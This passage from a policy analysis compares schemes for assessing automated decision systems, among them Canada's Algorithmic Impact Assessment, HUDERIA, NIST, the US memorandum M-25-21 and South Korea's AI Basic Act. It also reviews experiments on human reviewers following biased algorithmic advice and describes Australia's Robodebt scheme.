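Canada's federal government ties oversight to impact much more tightly. Since April 2020, all new automated decision systems in its departments have had to comply with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive's stated aim is to reduce risks to clients, federal institutions and Canadian society. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only advise an officer. A department therefore cannot avoid an assessment by having a person sign each decision.

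The department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. It must publish the final result. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The system's risk points, as a percentage of 169, place it in one of four levels.

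| Level | Share of maximum risk score | Impact | Who may decide individual cases | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | The system, without direct human involvement | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | The system, without direct human involvement | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High | A human, with specific points of intervention along the way | The department's deputy head |
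| IV | 76–100% | Very high | A human, with specific points of intervention along the way | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still cites the 2023 text and describes the rule for the two highest levels in the same terms.

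The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments, kept the division between the upper and lower levels but described the human role more fully. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and could override the system, and an assistant deputy minister would have to approve the system. At Levels III and IV, people would also review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. At every level, departments would record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. The records would give a supervisor some of the information that no individual caseworker has.

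The directive covers all three forms of oversight, but only two vary with the score. At higher scores, a human must be in the loop for each decision, and the human in command is more senior, ranging from a programme's managers to ministers. Testing for bias and monitoring outcomes, the work of a human on the loop, are compulsory at every level. This is sensible because a low-scoring system can still treat one group worse than another.

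#### A score worked through

Suppose a Canadian department wanted to use the benefits screener from the earlier examples. The screener's points below are invented, but the maximums are the current official ones.

| Risk area | What it covers | Maximum | Screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automation, vulnerable clients, legal authority | 22 | 14 |
| System | Who built it, who is accountable for it | 17 | 6 |
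| Algorithm | Whether people can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it supports | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, dignity, health, income and ecosystems; reversibility and duration | 52 | 32 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, bias, security | 55 | 32 |
| Total | | 169 | 94 |

The raw score is 94 out of 169, or 55.6%, which is Level III. A caseworker must make the final decision on each claim, and the deputy head must approve the system.

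The department may then qualify for a deduction. If its mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, which is 61.6 of the 77 points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. If it falls short, there is no deduction at all. In symbols, with *R* for the raw score and *M* for the mitigation score:

- current score = *R*, if *M* is below 61.6
- current score = 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is 61.6 or more

With 60 mitigation points, the screener keeps its raw score of 94 and stays at Level III. With 62, its score falls to 79.9, or 47.3% of the maximum, which is Level II. The department then needs neither a person to decide each claim nor the deputy head's approval. It might earn the two extra points by consulting another outside group or improving the audit trail. The same deduction can move any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

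Some reduction makes sense, because thorough testing and a good appeals process make software less dangerous. But the formula does not account for whether the safeguards suit the harm. A better audit trail helps investigators after a claimant has lost the rent money, but a caseworker might have prevented the loss. The abrupt cutoff at 80% also gives a department just below it a strong reason to look for the few points it needs.

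Once the level is set, the department cannot lower it by carrying out the measures required at that level. Only a new assessment with updated information can change it.

#### A published score

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which runs the federal payroll, has published an assessment of a prototype AI assistant for its long backlog of payroll cases. The assistant gathers the records and rules relevant to each case and recommends how to resolve it. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* reports a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 38 and a current score of 46, which made the system Level II.

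The department used an earlier version of the tool with lower maximums. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists them as 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. The department's 38 mitigation points were 83% of the maximum, enough for the 15% deduction, which lowered its risk score from 54 to 46 (0.85 × 54 = 45.9). The deduction did not change the level, since 54 points is 43% of the maximum and 46 points is 37%.

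At Level II, the directive would have allowed the assistant to resolve pay cases by itself, but the department chose to leave every decision to its compensation agents, who can check and correct the assistant's analysis.

The individual answers show how much the score depends on interpretation. PSPC gave the project three points for public scrutiny, three for vulnerable clients and four because the system's assessments involve judgement or discretion. The assistant advises on how much people should be paid, but PSPC rated its effect on individuals' economic interests as little or none, worth one point, which gave almost no weight to the risk of a wrong salary. PSPC also counted an expected benefit as a risk. It gave two points for a moderate effect on health and well-being, but its explanation describes only benefits, such as less repetitive work and lower stress for the agents.

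In a second case, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a machine-learning tool for the employment insurance workload a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, but the tool was still Level I because 30 points out of 126 is 24%. Three more raw points would have made it Level II, which adds an outside expert's review and a notice to clients but still does not require a human decision-maker.

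#### How reliable the answers are

Departments assess their own systems, and most questions leave little room for explanation. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examined the assessment of a system that sorts Canadian visa applications and found that only nine of its 65 risk questions asked for a long answer. As a result, the published form contained little about how officials used the system or whom it affected. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised the tool for yes-or-no questions that seem subjective, such as whether the stakes of a decision are very high or the algorithm is hard to explain. It also objected that the assessment covers effects without tracing them to the technical choices that cause them.

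The government responded to some of this in 2025 by adding more detailed questions and more space for explanations. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) drops the question about very high stakes but keeps the one about explaining the algorithm. Departments must now answer good questions about collective harm: which groups of clients would suffer most, what share of clients the system covers and whether its performance differs between groups.

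Harm to society as a whole gets less attention. The risk questions on rights, dignity, health and income are about individuals, and two others cover ecosystems. "Canadian society" appears only in a question about the system's positive effects. A department that expected its screener to weaken public confidence in the benefits system would have no obvious place to record this and would receive no points for it.

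The instructions for uncertain answers also favour the department. If it does not know the answer to a question, it should choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never investigated a risk can therefore score lower than one that has investigated it and found a problem. Some questions allow the answer "unsure" and require an explanation, so the public can at least see what the department does not know.

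Even an accurate score doesn't establish that the required oversight is adequate. A witness who had worked on the directive told the Canadian Parliament that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet for each requirement, and that nobody had developed one (transcript at openparliament.ca). At Level III, the 2023 directive requires a human to make the final decision but sets no minimum time for making it. The rules do bind departments, because the Treasury Board can impose consequences for non-compliance under Canada's financial administration law.

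### Adding up unlike harms

The main objection to a scheme like Canada's is that it adds up scores for things that have no common unit. A point for an irreversible loss of rights counts the same as a point for combining several data sources, so enough minor problems can outweigh a grave one, and a system with a grave problem can still get a low total.

The impact area is officially worth at most 52 of the 169 points, or 31%. A system could receive the worst possible answer to every question about its effects, including very high and perpetual harm to people's rights, and still be only Level II if it scored no points elsewhere. The questions about data are worth slightly more than those about impact. In the payroll assessment, answers about data produced 31 of the 54 points, and answers about the project, the algorithm and the effects on people produced the other 23.

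Defenders of scoring can reply that such extreme cases hardly ever occur. A system that can do irreversible harm to people's rights will usually also handle personal data, serve vulnerable clients and involve judgement, so it will collect points in several areas. The total is also meant to sort systems into four administrative classes, which requires much less precision than measuring harm. Officials who refuse to use numbers still have to weigh income against privacy, but they do so out of public view, and each may do it differently. Because Canada publishes its method, outsiders can object to the weights and the government can change them. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* recounts several such changes, and the team in charge regards the tool as a work in progress.

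This is a good reason to have a score, but a weaker reason to let the total alone decide whether a person must be involved. Setting a minimum level would solve most of the problem. For example, the department could assign at least Level III to any system whose effects on rights are both very high and irreversible, whatever its total, and still use the score for everything else. However, a minimum would not help with harm to society until the questionnaire covered such harm.

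### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a method for assessing AI systems, called HUDERIA, that avoids adding harms together. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the method in November 2024 to assess how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because HUDERIA includes effects on democracy and the rule of law, it covers more than Article 27 of the AI Act, under which a harm has to fall on identifiable people.

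The method has four parts. Assessors first study the system's context (its purpose, design and place of use) and consider whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. They consult people the system could affect, then grade each potential harm and plan how to deal with it. They repeat the work as the system or its surroundings change.

Four variables determine the grade. *Scale* is how grave the harm would be. *Scope* is how widely it would spread, including how many people it would reach. *Reversibility* is how far it would be possible to restore the people or institutions affected to their earlier position. *Probability* is how likely the harm is. An assessor of the benefits screener might reach these judgements:

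| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights: a claimant loses a home after a wrongly stopped payment | Very grave | A few households | Very hard to reverse | Low |
| Human rights: the agency investigates one group more often | Moderate | Thousands of people | Partly reversible | High |
| Rule of law: officials can no longer give proper reasons for their decisions | Grave | Every claimant, and public trust in the agency | Slow to reverse | Uncertain |

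A points system might give the first two harms the same total, since the first is more severe and the second is more likely and widespread. But the eviction needs a caseworker to oversee it, while the unequal investigations need a supervisor and the third harm needs the head of the agency. Keeping the four grades separate preserves the information an assessor needs to match the overseer to the harm. A wide scope, for example, indicates that reviewing single cases will not be enough.

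HUDERIA does not require the assessor to match human oversight to the grade of a harm. No grade triggers a human decision-maker or a minister's approval, as a score can under Canada's scheme. Human oversight is one possible measure in the final plan, which puts avoiding a harm first, reducing it second and compensating for it last. Two careful teams could grade the same harm identically and choose different oversight, and an agency that wanted to keep its software could grade an inconvenient harm as improbable. Grades in the last row would also rest more on argument than on data.

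HUDERIA is a non-binding method that accompanies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify the treaty must ensure that public bodies, and private ones acting for them, assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking severity and probability into account. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but they may choose a method other than HUDERIA.

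### Standards and national rules elsewhere

ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard published in May 2025, gives organisations guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and societies. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should approve it and how to document foreseeable benefits and harms. Organisations set their own thresholds for sensitive uses and their own scales of impact. A company could require a senior manager's approval for any use with a severe effect on a community, a rule much like Canada's. Another company could follow the same guidance but set its threshold so high that none of its products reached it.

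The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework covers harm to people, including individuals, groups and society, as well as harm to organisations and ecosystems. An organisation that follows it has separate tasks for estimating the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, defining and documenting human oversight, and deciding whether the system should go ahead. The organisation also sets its own risk tolerance. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Misinformation and climate change are among the clearest examples of harm to society or the environment, so removing the references would give assessors less reason to raise them.

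The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued binding instructions to US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memorandum, a use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The "principal basis" test is much like the SCHUFA judgment's test of whether a decision-maker draws strongly on a score. As under the AI Act, having a human overseer does not by itself take a use out of the category.

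Agencies had a year to either apply a set of minimum practices to their high-impact uses or stop those uses. The practices include testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in some circumstances. Classifying a use as high-impact triggers the duty to provide oversight. The impact assessment informs how the agency provides it, but no finding in the assessment leads to a fixed amount or kind of oversight. The definition of high-impact centres on decisions about rights and safety, so a gradual loss of public trust would not qualify a use.

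South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also covers private companies. It classes AI as high-impact if it could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas, which include hiring, loan decisions, health care, energy and eligibility for public services. Businesses that provide such AI must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users and have people supervise it. They only have to make efforts to assess its effects on basic rights, although public bodies should give preference to products that have been assessed. A company can therefore be required to have people supervise its AI without having worked out which harms they should look for. The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

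The table compares the seven schemes. For Canada, the entry on oversight again follows the 2023 text.

| Scheme | Unit assessed | Harms counted | Oversight triggered | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | An AI system, by its developer or user | Effects on users, people subject to decisions, workers, society, democracy and the environment | None; the team describes its own | No |
| Canada's directive and assessment | A system that makes or supports a federal administrative decision | Effects on individuals, groups of clients and ecosystems | A human final decision and higher approval from Level III | Yes, for federal departments |
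| HUDERIA | An AI system in its context | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | None fixed; the assessor chooses measures for each harm | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | An AI system and its foreseeable uses | Effects on individuals, groups and societies | Whatever the organisation's own thresholds require | No |
| NIST framework | An AI system in its context | Harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, with society included under people | None fixed; the organisation sets its own risk tolerance | No |
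| US memorandum M-25-21 | A federal agency's use of AI | Significant effects on rights or safety | Human oversight for every high-impact use, unless the agency waives it | Yes, for federal agencies |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | An AI product or service in a listed area | Significant effects on life, safety or basic rights | Human supervision for all high-impact AI | Yes, for businesses, with fines delayed |

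## What controlled experiments show about human overseers

Assessors can learn how often people succeed at oversight from experiments that give participants advice with a known bias and record their decisions. Three outcomes matter. *Accuracy* is how good the final decisions are. *Unequal treatment* means that similar people from different groups get different results. *Willingness to override* is how often people depart from the advice. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, a reviewer who overrides half of a system's outputs may be correcting its mistakes or adding new ones.

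### Professionals who knew the advice could discriminate

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals had to choose among 528 "applicants", members of the public whose behaviour the researchers had already measured. Each applicant had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back in a game played for money.

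The researchers trained software to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality. Some professionals received generic advice, some received fair advice, and the rest received none. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants, and earned more if a chosen applicant had added up more numbers or repaid more of the loan. The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

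The warning made no measurable difference. The professionals followed both versions equally often and rated them as equally fair. Even when the software graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Their independence did not make them more accurate. The table shows how well the chosen applicants had performed and how well the recommended ones would have performed.

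| Advice | Points repaid: chosen borrower | Points repaid: recommended borrower | Correct sums: chosen worker | Correct sums: recommended worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The professionals without advice did no better than chance, and advice didn't help. The table probably overstates how much they lost by ignoring the advice, because the software was trained on the same 528 people it was assessing. The table also shows that the fair recommendations were less profitable than the generic ones in this task.

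Without advice, the professionals chose a woman over a comparable man about 54% of the time. Fair advice removed this slight preference for women. In their peer-reviewed paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that generic advice replaced it with discrimination against women. The detailed results in their longer report show a more limited effect. Generic advice reduced the preference for women overall, and turned it into a bias against them among male professionals. Both publications report that generic advice led professionals to choose fewer Italians, and that fair advice did not remove German professionals' existing nationality bias.

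People can mostly ignore the advice and still pass on its bias. If the advice shifts the probability of each choice by five percentage points, it changes an average of 0.6 decisions out of 12, which nobody would notice in their own work. Over 1,000 choices, it changes an average of 50, all in the same direction.

The Commission unit that ran the study first reported that overseers largely ignored AI advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024). It later stressed that they were just as likely to follow unfair advice as fair advice, and concluded that oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Both summaries are accurate. By largely ignoring the software, the professionals must have reduced the effect of its bias towards men compared with a fully automatic system. But they did not distinguish good advice from bad, which they would need to do to correct the system.

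In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Without guidance or feedback, even a well-meaning reviewer has little chance to improve. The study's main limitation is that its task, adding up numbers, is a poor substitute for a real job. A recruiter who knows the work might judge real applicants better than chance.

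### Biased advice on equally qualified candidates

The professionals in Italy and Germany relied on the software too little to benefit from it, but people in a US experiment on screening CVs relied on biased advice almost completely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people recruited online. In each scenario, the participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which the participant chose that candidate.

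The researchers simulated the recommendations. For the "moderate" bias, they measured how strongly three language models preferred White candidates when ranking CVs, and used the same rate. They also reversed the preference to see whether people would follow a bias against White candidates. Under "severe" bias, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The participants picked three people, so they had to favour one group by two to one. The table shows how often the advice and the participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

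| Type of advice | Advice favours White candidates | Participants favour White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Without advice from the system, participants treated the groups equally. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched the bias almost exactly. They resisted only the most extreme advice, and only slightly. Rating the recommendations as low quality offered limited protection, since participants who did so were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the advice was severely biased against those candidates.

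These participants were not necessarily careless. When four candidates are about equally good, an employer loses nothing by using a recommendation to choose among them, and each resulting shortlist is defensible. As with the caseworkers' files, the discrimination becomes clear only across many decisions.

The 90% in this study is how often people favoured a racial group, whereas the 55% in the Joint Research Centre's is how often they took a single recommendation, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The settings also differed. Wilson and colleagues paid a flat fee, used CVs of similar quality and didn't tell participants that the advice might be biased. Gaudeul and colleagues paid for good choices and gave a warning. Either study could be a poor guide to an office where reviewers know the job, handle hundreds of files and answer to a manager.

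The bias in the advice may also change faster than reviewers can learn to recognise it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit of 14 language models, each of which answered "yes" or "no" to pairs of otherwise comparable CVs for 24,024 job postings. The direction of racial bias reversed between generations of models. The audit didn't involve human reviewers, but it makes the reversed advice in Wilson and colleagues' experiment more relevant. Recruiters trained to watch for bias against one group may be looking for the wrong bias after their employer updates its software.

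### The 2019 risk-assessment experiments and later findings

Research on human overseers predates language models. In the United States, courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial. Judges make the decision, so the software's effect depends on how they use its estimate. Green and Chen (2019) tested this in *Disparate Interactions* with 554 people recruited online. Each read 25 short profiles of real defendants and estimated the risk from 0% to 100%. One group saw the software's estimate, and a comparison group saw the same profiles without it.

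Participants earned more for more accurate estimates, under a rule that encourages people to report what they think the risk is. The reward for each estimate was 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted risk and *y* is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. For a defendant who complied, an estimate of 0% earned the full reward and an estimate of 50% earned three quarters of it.

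To measure the software's influence, Green and Chen compared average estimates for the same defendant:

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

The software's influence is (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*), where *t* is the average estimate among people who saw the software's estimate, *c* is the average among those who didn't, and *r* is the software's estimate. If people estimate 30% on their own and 40% after seeing the software's estimate of 50%, its influence is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30), or one half.

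Participants who received the software's advice were less accurate than the software alone. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do. They also used the advice differently depending on the defendant's race. When the software suggested a higher risk than people would have estimated on their own, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely for Black defendants to estimate a higher risk than the software did.

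Later that year, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* added a lending task and varied how people received the advice. Almost every version made people more accurate than they were alone. But no version enabled participants to reliably judge the software's accuracy, rely on it more when it was right, or use it without racial bias. Participants in both studies were members of the public, so the results do not establish how judges or loan officers behave.

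Later experiments produced some different results. The Joint Research Centre's study included professionals, who also could not tell good advice from bad. It did not find that advice made people more accurate, and their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with advice as without it. Wilson and colleagues found that advice introduced bias in people who showed none without it.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a more favourable effect from a field experiment in child protection, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The workers could see a risk score for some children but not for others. Among children with low scores, racial disparities in harm were smaller when workers could see the score. This finding applies only to part of the caseload, but it comes from workers whose decisions had real consequences. Algorithmic advice can therefore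 reduce unequal treatment as well as increase it.

The accuracy results also depend on the comparison. Most experimenters ask whether people decide better with a system than without one, which is what an employer wants to know before buying it. To judge oversight, an assessor needs to know whether the system does better with a reviewer than alone. In Green and Chen's first experiment and in the Joint Research Centre's, the reviewer made the results less accurate than the system's own advice. This undermines the assumption that a reviewer can only help, but it doesn't mean organisations should remove reviewers, because accuracy is only one reason to have them.

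### Designs that helped, and some that didn't

The most dependable improvement in these experiments came from changing the advice. Fair advice removed the gender gap among the professionals in Italy and Germany, and participants in Wilson and colleagues' study treated racial groups about equally when given neutral advice. These results support the AI Act's preference for reducing risks through design first. However, fair advice did not reduce German professionals' bias against Italians, so changing the advice isn't a complete solution.

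Having the reviewer make a preliminary decision before seeing the system's suggestion can also help, because the suggestion then can't determine which facts the reviewer looks for. Ben Green (2021) reviewed the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and called this design promising. A caseworker might read a claimant's file and record a view before learning that the software had flagged it. The method takes time, and it won't work if the caseworker sees only flagged files and knows it. Letting a person choose from a short list of likely answers, as in the conformal prediction studies, is another way to give the person and the system different tasks.

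Explanations help human overseers less than policymakers tend to assume. In studies that Green reviewed, they didn't help people make better use of predictions. Some made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Showing people the inner workings of a model made them worse at spotting its errors. Wilson and colleagues reviewed newer research and report more mixed results. Some types of explanation reduce over-reliance, and they are more valuable when the task is difficult. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the advice came with a grade for every characteristic, so people could see that the generic version marked women down. They still followed it as often as the fair version.

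People show automation bias when they miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Training helps somewhat, but according to Green, both errors can persist after training and after explicit instructions to check the system. Keeping overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 aims to do, may therefore achieve little by itself.

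Wilson and colleagues studied the implicit association test, which employers already use in bias training. People taking the test sort words and pictures quickly, which reveals how readily they link a racial group with high or low status. When participants took the test before screening CVs, they chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype up to 13% more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Participants screened the CVs immediately after the test, so the experiment could not show whether an annual training day would have any effect a month later.

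The effects of time limits and financial incentives are less clear. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes to match the pressure of real CV screening, so their results can't show whether more time would have helped. Green and Chen paid people for good decisions, as did the Joint Research Centre, and both still found serious failures. Neither tested what happens when an employer rewards people for catching a system's mistakes rather than for making profitable choices.

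*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, proposes a more informative test. It would compare recruiters who work alone, recruiters who receive a prediction, and recruiters who also receive reasons linked to evidence in the application. The researchers would record the time taken, the share of errors corrected and the severity of the remaining errors. They would also check whether recruiters defer to the system more for some groups of applicants than for others. An employer could run much of this test on past applications before using a tool.

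### Green's argument for justifying the system first

Given these failures, Green argues that the evidence does not support relying on any of the three approaches he found in 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a nominal reviewer. Others let officials depart from the algorithm at their discretion. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that officials can override the system, understand it and avoid depending on it.

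Green's second argument is that when a government relies on them anyway, the promise of human review reassures the public and weakens objections to a flawed system. It also moves blame from the managers who bought the system to the staff who operate it. His example is a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that may never do so.

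He therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable regardless of the system's accuracy, as he believes police facial recognition is. If not, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
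|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with an algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mainly or entirely decides | People decide, with an algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, the agency would also need evidence that its planned oversight works. The benefits agency, for example, would need results from something like the test with planted files before it started screening. The agency would publish its reasons, and could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved them. Article 27 of the AI Act requires less, because a deployer only has to describe its oversight.

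The experiments support Green's claim that reviewers often fail better than his claim that a promise of review makes agencies accept worse systems. No participant had to decide whether to buy a system, so the experiments can't establish the second claim, and Green relies on legal reasoning and cases for it. His recommendation doesn't depend on proving that claim, however. If some designs work and others fail, an agency can't know which kind it has without testing, which is reason enough to ask for evidence.

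Public approval is a less certain safeguard because a majority may accept a system whose errors fall on a small or unpopular group. The demand for evidence could also favour existing practice, since an agency doesn't normally have to prove that its unaided staff decide well. Those staff may decide badly, as did the professionals who chose no better than chance without software.

### Is bad design a case against oversight?

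Defenders of oversight can object that these experiments tested it under poor conditions. Participants used an unfamiliar system for a few minutes, without colleagues to consult. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study had no feedback and no guidance on when to override. On this view, the overseers' failures are a reason to improve systems and training, not to remove human oversight. Participants also had only the facts on the screen, whereas a loan officer can telephone an applicant to ask about a gap in their income. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, considers human judgement indispensable in lending when a case is ambiguous.

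Green agrees that better design should bring some improvement, and he rejects leaving algorithms to run without people. But he doubts that design can solve the whole problem, because judging whether a system's prediction is right can be harder than making a prediction. He adds that even perfect review would not help if the system's purpose were unjust. For example, a reviewer who catches every false match makes a surveillance system more accurate and perhaps harder to oppose.

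The objection succeeds against anyone who concludes that oversight can't work. Evidence is still needed, because anyone who believes that oversight works when it is well designed should want to know whether a particular design is good. The two sides are also closer than they seem. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a specific output, which is roughly what the expert group called a human in the loop. His case against relying on that judgement is partly a case for his alternative, in which an institution decides whether to use the system at all. That alternative resembles the group's human in command.

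### What a short task leaves out

Each participant in these experiments made few decisions, from four shortlists in one study to 25 risk estimates in another. The researchers could detect discrimination only because they combined the decisions of hundreds of people and compared the groups. Neither Wilson and colleagues' participants nor the Joint Research Centre's professionals had those combined figures or the authority to suspend the system. The results are therefore strong evidence about humans in the loop but tell us very little about humans on the loop.

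Longer studies can follow what happens to people after a decision. The child protection trial measured harm to children as well as the workers' choices. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a randomised study in which an AI voice conducted job interviews and human recruiters still decided whom to hire. The researchers tracked job offers, how many people started work, how long they stayed and how productive they were. These outcomes are much closer to what an assessor needs, though they are still mostly harms and benefits to individual applicants and employers.

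Harm to society can depend on how many organisations use the same system. If ten employers each independently reject half of all qualified applicants, an applicant has about one chance in 1,000 of being rejected by all ten (0.5¹⁰). If all ten follow the same software's decisions, the chance is one in two. Each employer rejects half of them in both cases, so an experiment inside one employer would not reveal the difference. A 25-minute task would also miss slower harms, such as eligible people who stop claiming benefits or officials who lose their skills.

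## What happened where overseen systems were in use

Benefits officers, job counsellors and police review thousands of outputs over several years, whereas participants in an experiment review a few in one sitting. Inquiries, audits and administrative records sometimes reveal the results. People played different roles in five well-documented public systems. Australian officials removed a human check, while Dutch officials kept one and the harm continued. Figures from Poland and Spain show how often staff departed from the computer's suggestion. In one American county, a technical fault let researchers see whether staff noticed wrong scores.

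### Robodebt: a human check removed

The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed benefit overpayments dating back to 2010–11. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the social services minister proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, according to a later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

The scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread each total evenly over its period and treated any gap between the average and the reported earnings as a sign of overpayment.

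Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits and correctly reports no earnings for the other 13 fortnights. The year's income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation adds A$13,000 of earnings that never existed to the months without work, so the student wrongly appears to owe money.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated such gaps and could ask employers for payslips. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with records several years old. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission described the automation as extremely rigid, with business rules that allowed only predefined actions.

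Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages roughly A$4,000 per person. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

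Keeping the compliance officers might not have been enough. They would have prevented many false debts by asking for payslips, but none if they had been told to approve averaged figures, because income averaging itself was unlawful. Before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services warned throughout January and February 2015 that averaging might need a change in the law, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The Commission found that the proposal put to Cabinet was misleading. The people in charge therefore failed too, and they had more power than any caseworker to prevent the harm.

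APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia says that numerous tribunal decisions had rejected income averaging and that several oversight bodies had held inquiries. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt while the same method kept producing other debts. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, while a test case was before the Federal Court.

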